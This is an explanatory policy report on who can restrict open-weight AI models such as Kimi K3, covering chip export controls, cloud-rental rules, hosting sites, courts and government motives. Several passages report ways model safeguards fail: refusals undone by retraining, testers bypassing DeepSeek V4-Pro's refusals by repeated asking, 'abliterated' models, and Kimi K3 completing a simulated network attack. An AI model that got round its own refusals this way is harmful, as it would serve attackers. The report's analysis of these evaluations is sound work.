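# Who decides what happens to open AI models, and whether governments and technology firms want to restrict them

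## What open models are and what makes someone a decision-maker

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which is small enough to copy over the internet but far too large for an ordinary laptop to run.

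Many of the strongest open models of 2026 come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Amazon, OpenAI, Google and France's Mistral have also published weights. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone should restrict such models. Whether anyone will restrict them is a separate dispute, and the answer depends on who can and wants to.

### Open, closed and open source

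A closed model's weights stay on its developer's or a partner's computers, and users send the model requests and get answers back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models at all, such as Google's Flamingo. The next levels are models that people can use only through one application (the image generator Midjourney v7), models that outside software can call (Anthropic's Claude 4), and models that customers can also fine-tune, meaning train further on their own examples, without holding the weights (OpenAI's GPT-5).

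At the remaining three levels, the public can download the model. At the first, it gets the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the second, it also gets the training data and code, under a licence that limits use, as with BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project. At the third, the model is fully open, and the public gets all of these with no limits on use.

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software normally carries a licence with few conditions, whereas Meta attached restrictions to Llama and did not release the training code. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a definition of open-source AI, objects that without the training code or intermediate versions of a model, researchers cannot reproduce how its developer made it. This is a serious loss for science, but it matters less for control, because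 someone who has the weights can use and retrain a model without knowing how it was made. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to the weights as the issue that governance has to address.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model can monitor what people ask it, ban a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off, because every request passes through machines the company controls. Once the weights are public, copies run on other people's machines and those options are permanently lost, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

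Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

Safeguards inside the model are weak too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with a little more training. Sometimes no retraining is needed. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving hazardous material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may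 also reduce the model's useful abilities. Developers have to do this before release, which is one reason so many proposals for controlling open models concern that period.

Officials worry about the permanence of open models, but it is also much of their appeal to users. Users can run an open model privately, without sending data to its maker, and build on it knowing that no supplier can alter or withdraw it.

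### How far behind open models are

Because a release is permanent, the capability of the released models matters a great deal. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones by taking each open model's score on an index of AI progress and counting back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

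These lags show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day of its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The true lags may be longer because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other testers have found larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The testers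 used different tasks and looked at different open models, so some variation in their results is to be expected.

Hacking ability gets separate attention because it is easy to misuse. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from the gap of six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

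A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 illustrates such a gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American closed models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one out of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems.

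The gap may soon widen. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Raschka's December count is well short of that, though it will keep growing until a better open model comes out.

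### What "restrict" can mean

The word "restrict" covers a wide range of steps that governments can take. The table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Step | What it does | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | A government publishes test results or advice against a model | Anyone may still download, host and use it |
| Ban on government purchasing | Public agencies may not buy or use the model | Private use |
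| Liability for hosts | A site that distributes the weights risks lawsuits or fines | Copies on other sites and on private disks |
| Trade blacklist | Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods or technology to a named foreign developer, as with the US Entity List | Weights already published |
| Testing or licensing before release | A developer must pass tests or obtain permission before publishing | Earlier models, and developers in other countries |
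| Ban on possession | Keeping or running a copy becomes an offence | Nothing on paper, though the police must find the copy |

The order is only rough. For a Chinese developer that depends on American chips, being put on a trade blacklist could hurt far more than a test before release. Each step can also be stricter or milder. A warning may be only a published evaluation, such as CAISI's assessments of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, which President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to carry out. Testing may be voluntary and may exclude open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

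In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, set out the stronger options in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They include prohibiting wide distribution of the weights, controlling their export, licensing the firms that receive them, and requiring staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while checking for harm. An export control on weights stops a model from going abroad, whereas a blacklist stops goods and know-how from reaching a foreign developer.

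People who argue about whether governments "would restrict" open models often have different rows of this table in mind. Someone who says no democracy would ever do it may be picturing police seizing hard drives, while someone who says governments are bound to do it may be thinking of a rule that keeps a Chinese model off civil servants' laptops. Both could be right, and evidence for the second prediction is hardly evidence against the first. A forecast about restriction is of little use unless it specifies the step, and preferably the country and the kind of model too.

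### Power and motive

A relevant decision-maker has both the power to change whether someone builds, releases, hosts or uses an open model and a motive that could lead it to use that power. Neither is enough on its own to predict what an actor will do.

Hugging Face has the power to remove GLM-5.2 but little reason to do so. It is the main site on which developers publish open models, and it could delete this one from its servers at any time. Although AISI rated GLM-5.2 the most capable open model for hacking at the time of its tests, Hugging Face used it to help defend itself during a security breach, The Next Web reported. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

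The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibited military use by China, but Özcan and colleagues describe how the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Meta had no way to stop someone who already had the weights and was willing to ignore the licence.

Political scientists reason in much the same way about legislatures. The basic idea, according to Ganghof (2003) in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, is that an actor with the power to block a decision will use it to further her interests, and so will block what goes against them. Predicting what she will block therefore requires knowing her interests.

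The definition refers to a motive that *could* lead an actor to act, because motives change, and one actor can change another's. For example, liability for hosts would give Hugging Face a reason to use an ability it already has.

An actor's power is what it can do, and its motive is what it wants to do. What it ought to do is a separate question, but arguments about open models often move between the three. Supporters of restriction told NTIA that it would make biological weapons harder to build and deny rival countries a strategic advantage. Opponents replied that it would slow research, including safety research, and drive talent and investment abroad. Those arguments are about what the government ought to do. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, protects the publication of weights. That argument is about what the government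 can do, because if the courts agreed, a president who wanted a ban might be unable to impose one. Neither kind of argument shows what any particular president wants.

The most common error is to infer what will happen from what ought to happen. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should open a model only after credible evidence that they can manage its risks. A reader may find this entirely convincing and still expect developers not to do it. Özcan and colleagues also found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to release a model. The reverse error is to take a government's reluctance to restrict open models as proof that restriction would be a mistake.

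### Why agreement is hard

A government is rarely a single actor. A US statute needs approval from the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, or from two-thirds of both chambers if the president objects. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) calls individual or collective actors "veto players" if their agreement is needed to change the status quo. They can be institutional, such as presidents and legislative chambers, or partisan, such as the parties in a coalition government. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) argues that policy becomes more stable as their number rises or as they move further apart in ideology.

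A made-up scale shows why. Let 0 stand for no rules on open models and 10 for a ban on possession, with current law at 2. Each player accepts a new law only if it is closer to that player's ideal than the current law is. A president whose ideal is 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10. A Senate whose ideal is 3 will accept only what lies between 2 and 4, so the two can agree on a modest tightening at most. If a House whose ideal is 1 must also agree, nothing passes, because it accepts only what lies between 0 and 2. If the House's ideal were 5 instead, it would accept anything between 2 and 8, and adding it would make no difference because the Senate's limit is already tighter. An extra veto player can shrink the range of laws that can pass but never enlarge it. How much the range shrinks depends on what that player wants, which is why *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change*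 (Tsebelis, König and Debus, 2010) describes the framework as an interaction between institutional power, preferences and the position of the status quo.

This makes sweeping new laws against open models unlikely wherever many players must consent and some of them prefer the status quo. It matters less for milder steps, because an agency acting under an existing statute does not need the Senate's approval again, and a website can delete a file without anyone's consent. NTIA distinguished between restrictions the government could impose under its existing authorities and those that would require new ones. A ban on possession would almost certainly need a new law in the United States.

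Open models also fit the theory awkwardly in one respect. In the example, the status quo stays at 2 while the players argue. In reality, if open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, a legislature that debates for a year will end the year with stronger models already released and impossible to recall, so deadlock has much the same effect as permission. Release is even harder to prevent internationally. Every country that could build such a model would have to hold its developers back, because a single permissive country is enough to put the weights on the internet. NTIA counted this among the drawbacks of acting alone, because the risks persist whatever the United States decides if other capable countries do not restrict weights as well.

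## Who can stop an open model, from chips to users

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to customers of its own service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Until then, Moonshot, its government or any of a few suppliers of chips and computing power could have stopped or delayed the model. Since then, the model has not depended on anyone in particular, though users still need somewhere to run it.

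### Chips and export licences

US rules forbid anyone to sell Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence, but Moonshot seems to have used them. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had also used servers in Thailand with GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell. In November, Bloomberg described a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with similar chips inside China. Stan (2026) noted in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*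 that Moonshot disputes the documents behind that story.

Control over chips is more concentrated than control at any later stage. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, can forbid a sale. If these three had known where every chip was going, they could probably have prevented Moonshot from training a model of K3's size. But a buyer can resell a chip or rent it out after Nvidia ships it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Nvidia struck deals worth $12 billion with a customer, Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

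BIS has tried to close such routes one at a time. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that, since 2023, they have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country (Tolomia, 2026). In July it was formally investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese firms got their chips. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were still preliminary.

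K3's existence shows that the chip controls leak, but they may still have slowed Moonshot down. An article in Lawfare calls them imperfect but "biting". Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of the launch because it was short of chips, but this is weak evidence, since a sudden rush of customers can exhaust any company's computers. Better evidence is that its engineers had to make separate data centres from different cloud providers work together, an arrangement that a company able to buy chips freely would be unlikely to choose. Chinese replacements were scarce too, with customers waiting up to six months for large servers.

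### Cloud landlords and the rule of November 16

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them. For years BIS told cloud providers that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. So a Chinese developer could often rent the same chips in a third country that it could not import. Moonshot looked at data centres in Europe, mainly for capacity to run its models, but it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

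On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to restrict this kind of renting, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

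TPP, or total processing performance, measures how much computing a chip can do. BIS calculates it by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Counting the bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it does less precise arithmetic faster. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the limit of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Blackwell chips score higher, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

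This is a lot of computing for serving customers but little for training a frontier model. Moonshot reportedly advises anyone hosting K3 to connect at least 64 chips, so 750 would be enough for eleven such installations. But 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need almost eleven years to perform 10^26 operations, an amount that both American and Chinese officials have used to identify the most advanced models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule's threshold notably low. The rule replaces the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and which would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

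Buyers cannot get around the rule by splitting a big order between sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. The rule adds up capacity across such "linked data centres". Moonshot reportedly linked separate data centres in this way to train K3.

The licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the chips, not just the original exporter. That includes data centre operators that had no part in importing them, and American operators abroad are not exempt. The rule also covers chips installed years ago if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already rent more than the threshold to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing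 Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

The rule also covers middlemen. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it "looks through the direct customer". If a Singaporean firm rents chips and trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, BIS treats the Chinese company as the renter. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

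Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for preapproved parties.

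The rule treats Chinese companies the same whether or not they publish their models' weights. It matters for open models because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. If Moonshot cannot rent enough chips, the next model it releases for others to download will arrive later or be weaker. The rule is too late to stop K3, which Moonshot had published nearly four months earlier. Its first test will be K4, a much larger model for which Moonshot is reportedly seeking more Blackwell chips.

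The rule leaves developers several ways to train open models. It does not reduce the number of chips already in China, where the two cloud providers that reportedly helped train K3 operate. It also does not limit Chinese-made chips or developers from countries outside the restricted group, so Amazon and Mistral can train their next open models as before.

### The developer, its investors and its government

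Moonshot could have stopped K3 from becoming an open model more easily than anyone else, by not releasing the weights. Its first Kimi model was closed, and the company switched to open weights after a poor reception, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. K3 was also effectively closed for eleven days in July.

Investors have less power. They can refuse to fund the next model or press the company to charge for it, but they cannot withdraw weights that have already been released. *Kimi's Tightrope* predicts that Moonshot will go public before long, which may increase investors' influence because a listed company has to show shareholders how it will recover the cost of training.

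The Chinese government can overrule both. In October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that need approval. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the criteria for models include training with 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters (K3 has 2.8 trillion), and ranking in the world's top ten. Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would remain unrestricted, so the government could keep a model's weights in China while foreigners continued paying to use it. The consultation closed on November 15, and the controls' effect on open models depends on the final text. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that the government can stop the flow of open models, not a decision to do so.

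A developer's home government is powerful because it has jurisdiction over the company and can act before a model is released. The US government can make K4 more expensive for Moonshot to train, but it cannot order the company to keep the weights private.

### Hosting sites and cloud resellers

Moonshot stored most of K3's weights at about four bits each, so the files take up 1.56 terabytes. Hosting sites and payment companies have removed other AI tools before. Hugging Face, which holds the main public copy of K3, could delete it at any time, but could not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

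Running K3 requires much more equipment than storing it. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists eight GB300 chips as its test hardware, far fewer than the 64 chips Moonshot suggests but still out of reach for almost any household. Most people who use K3 therefore send requests to a company that runs it for them. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). NVIDIA has offered K3 on a trial service since August 20.

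These resellers are a more useful point of control than the download page. There are fewer of them than potential downloaders, they have business addresses, and their customers would notice if they stopped. Stopping one would have little effect, because its customers could switch to another in minutes, but a government could reach all the large ones in its own country at once.

The licence published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets people use, change, share and sell the model free of charge. However, a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in total over any 12 months. Internal use is exempt, and so are services that only relay requests to another host. *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models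 exceeds it.

The condition gives Moonshot some control after release, because it can refuse to make a deal with a large host. It also gives American officials a contract they could forbid. *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that earning revenue makes regulation possible. Earlier Kimi models required no deal, so an American host could download one and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. The Commerce Department has a little-used power, the ICTS rule (for information and communications technology and services), to block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a security risk. The Treasury could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make the contract illegal.

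### Businesses and individuals

Companies that build on open models together determine whether a release has much effect on the economy, but each decides on its own whether to use it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, a July 2026 letter from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open models in their products. One firm giving up K3 changes little, though a large firm can have more influence if others build on its product. For example, PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing a recent product on an earlier Moonshot model.

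Governments can influence these firms through procurement rules and legal risk. A company that sells to the government or handles export-controlled technology may drop a Chinese model long before any law requires it to. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns such companies that how they interact with one could violate export rules. A general ban would be much harder to define. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

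Individuals are the hardest group to control. Anyone can keep K3 on a hard drive that costs a few hundred dollars, without any company's approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* judged an American ban nearly impossible to enforce for this reason. But hardly any individuals can run K3 at a useful speed without renting chips, so a ban on using it would be easier to enforce than a ban on possessing it. This would not be true of a small model that people can run on their own laptops.

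### What export law can reach after publication

Export controls work best on things that move from a known seller to a known buyer. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict two closed models. The Commerce Department's order, issued solely as an unpublished letter to Anthropic on June 12, required the company to get a licence before making its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government exempted some trusted partners on June 26, and Fable returned on July 1. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department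 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell an individual company that it needs a licence.

If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could not have switched the model off. A similar letter could perhaps delay an American developer that was about to publish a model, but American export regulations do not cover technology that is already "published". In 2024, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that a model counts as published only if it is freely available to the public "without limitation on distribution", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024).

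The Biden administration kept this exemption in the first American export control on weights. Its rule of January 2025 covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations but left out published ones. Many open models would therefore have escaped it, "depending on the terms of their license", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). On Microsoft's reading, an American model with a licence like K3's might not have qualified for the exemption, because large hosts need permission to sell access to it. That no longer matters, because the rule of November 2026, which constrains China's open developers more than any other, also removed the control on weights. It was the only American export control written specifically for them.

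According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a practical reason for the old exemption is that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of published weights. Export controls also can't keep out K3, which came from China, because they govern what leaves the United States or passes between foreign countries with American technology in it. To block K3, Washington would need a power over incoming transactions, such as the ICTS rule or sanctions.

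Those powers may not cover a simple download. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might treat downloading an open model as a transfer of "information", which the law exempts, rather than as a service the government can block. If he is right, the US government could stop Amazon from signing a contract with Moonshot but not stop an Amazon engineer from downloading Moonshot's model at home.

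### What courts can block

A court can undo a restriction if the agency had no power to impose it or if the Constitution forbids it. The remote-access rule could be challenged on the first ground. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers therefore doubt that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. A challenge would still be hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The challenger would have to show that the bureau had gone beyond the act or violated the Constitution.

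The order against Anthropic has a similar weakness. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export rules do not count "theoretical or potential access" to technology as a release of it. They also do not treat sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, with foreigners in the United States as an export. Someone who chats with a hosted model sees even less of its workings than someone who has a program's object code. The government's best reply is that people can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to release. Handing over an open model's weights, by contrast, is clearly a transfer, but once the weights are public, the exemption for published technology applies.

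The constitutional challenge would rest on the First Amendment. Supporters of the challenge say that weights are information and that publishing information is speech. They can point to the encryption cases of the 1990s, in which some American judges treated computer code as speech. Opponents reply that nobody writes weights by hand or reads them to learn what someone thinks, so weights are more like a machine part than a pamphlet, and the government may regulate what they do.

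*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Limits on releasing open models could still be challenged, because the paper also classifies them as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, and they usually insist on clear standards and quick review by a judge. A licensing system that met those conditions might survive, but one that gave officials open-ended power to refuse releases would be more likely to be struck down.

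Who goes to court also matters. Moonshot, a foreign company acting abroad, probably has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to host or read its files do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American researcher who wanted K3 could cite that case, although the court would first have to accept that weights are comparable to a magazine.

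The free-speech argument is therefore strongest against the most drastic measures, such as a ban on publishing or possessing weights. It is weak against a rule about what federal agencies may buy, and weaker still against chip controls, which restrict computing but not publication. A government that wants to avoid a free-speech challenge has good reason to act on chips.

### Voters, states, smaller countries and international bodies

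Voters choose some of these decision-makers, but they fail the power test as direct actors because they have no direct power over a particular model, except in US states where they can pass laws by ballot.

US states have some power to stop an open model. A state can ban a model from its own agencies' computers and make companies that do business there liable for harm, but it cannot license chips or negotiate with Beijing. Nvidia has its headquarters in California and Hugging Face has an office in New York, so a law in either state could affect much of the chain from chips to users. Congress could override such a law, and a court might strike it down for interfering with interstate commerce.

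A smaller country's power to stop an open model depends on what is on its territory. Taiwan, home to TSMC, could disrupt the global supply of advanced chips. Thailand and Malaysia have data centres that Chinese firms may want to rent, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both countries also face pressure from Washington, which has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations. A country with neither chips nor large data centres can control only what its own residents and agencies do.

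Most international bodies lack the power to stop an open model. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned the United States that it should not be able to "turn off the switch" on other countries' AI, but the G7 had no means of reversing the order against Anthropic. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, leaves every licensing decision to its members, and China is not a member. The European Union is the exception, because it can pass laws that bind companies in 27 countries.

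| Actor | Lever over a model like Kimi K3 | Reach | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and TSMC | Refuse to sell or make chips | Most frontier developers, before training | BIS can forbid a sale they want to make |
| BIS | Chip licences, the remote-access rule, the Entity List | Advanced chips worldwide, if it can trace them; not published weights | The president, Congress, and courts on narrow grounds |
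| Cloud landlords | Refuse or end a rental | Their own data centres | BIS and the host country |
| Countries with chip factories or data centres | Permits, disclosure rules, their own export controls | Facilities on their territory | Nobody formally, but Washington can retaliate |
| Moonshot | Keep the weights private; set licence terms | Complete before release; mainly large resellers afterwards | The Chinese government |
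| Moonshot's investors | Withhold money | Future models | Other investors, and the Chinese government |
| The Chinese government | Require approval to export weights | All Chinese developers, before release | No outside body |
| Hugging Face and other hosting sites | Delete the files | Their own sites | Governments where they operate |
| Cloud resellers | Stop offering the model | Their own customers | Moonshot through its licence; governments through sanctions |
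| Business users | Choose another model | Their own products | Governments, as regulators and customers |
| Individuals | Decide whether to keep or run a copy | Their own machines | Police, if they can find the copy |
| Congress | Pass a new law | People and companies under US jurisdiction | The president, by veto; courts |
| US courts | Block a rule or law | American government action only | Higher courts; Congress, on the meaning of statutes |
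| US states | Purchasing bans, liability | Companies doing business in the state | Congress and the courts |
| European Union | Binding law | Companies operating in its 27 members | Its own courts |
| Other international bodies | Recommendations, shared control lists | Whatever their members carry out | Any member that declines to act |
| Voters | Elections; ballot measures in some states | Officials, and rarely a particular model | Courts, for ballot measures |

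## Why governments might want to restrict open models, and why they might not

Governments, and companies that governments can command, hold most of the means to stop an open model. Governments' reasons to restrict open models are mainly about security, while their reasons not to are mainly about money, influence and doubt that a restriction would work. Many governments have both kinds of reason. In a July 2026 speech, for example, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open-source AI and "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

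### The security argument

A state normally reserves serious force for itself and keeps the designs of its worst weapons secret. An open model that could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid would undermine both policies, because the state could not choose who used it or take it back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to advanced AI in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he points out that a finished model is a large file, so a spy who copies it gets everything its developer paid for. He compares this to the Nazis obtaining a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. He is writing about theft, but a developer that published such a model's weights would make the same file available to every foreign government.

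Another essay in the series, *IV. The Project*, forecasts that the US government will take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thinks this would be for the best, but says his main claim is that it will happen. He expects AI to become the decisive military technology and private companies to fail to protect it from Chinese spies. Once officials understand this, he argues, they will not leave AI to a startup, just as they would not have left the atomic bomb to one. The leading companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not have to nationalise them.

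He argues that fear is what finally moves officials to act. In late February 2020, he recalls, almost nobody in American public life took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects a similar reaction to AI after the first "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as a model helping novices to make bioweapons or hacking critical systems by itself. He also expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. It set up a committee on uranium in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full bomb project began only in December 1941.

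This makes the theory hard to test before the dates it gives, because it predicts that governments will do nothing until they act drastically. A government that ignores open models today might ban them soon or might ignore them for years.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner rejects publishing everything, because China would get American superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) for free and could then outbuild the United States, while terrorists and rogue states would get new weapons. But he expects developers to keep publishing models a couple of years behind the frontier. He also expected the gap between closed and open models to grow, since the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, but by Raschka's count it has hardly grown so far. The strongest open models are now Chinese, so guarding American companies more closely might slow the next Chinese models but would not remove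 those already published.

Aschenbrenner's view has some official support. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that enough investment will produce AGI and that armed forces will need it, but denies that a government takeover must follow. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with Boeing partly supports that doubt, since Boeing sells airliners to anyone even though it may sell stealth fighters only to the government. A government could likewise control the most dangerous AI models and leave the rest to the market.

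### Whether an incident would turn governments against open models

Some people who want open models to survive worry that opinion could suddenly turn against them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that "one misuse could end openness altogether". They note that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which are copies that someone has deliberately stripped of safeguards.

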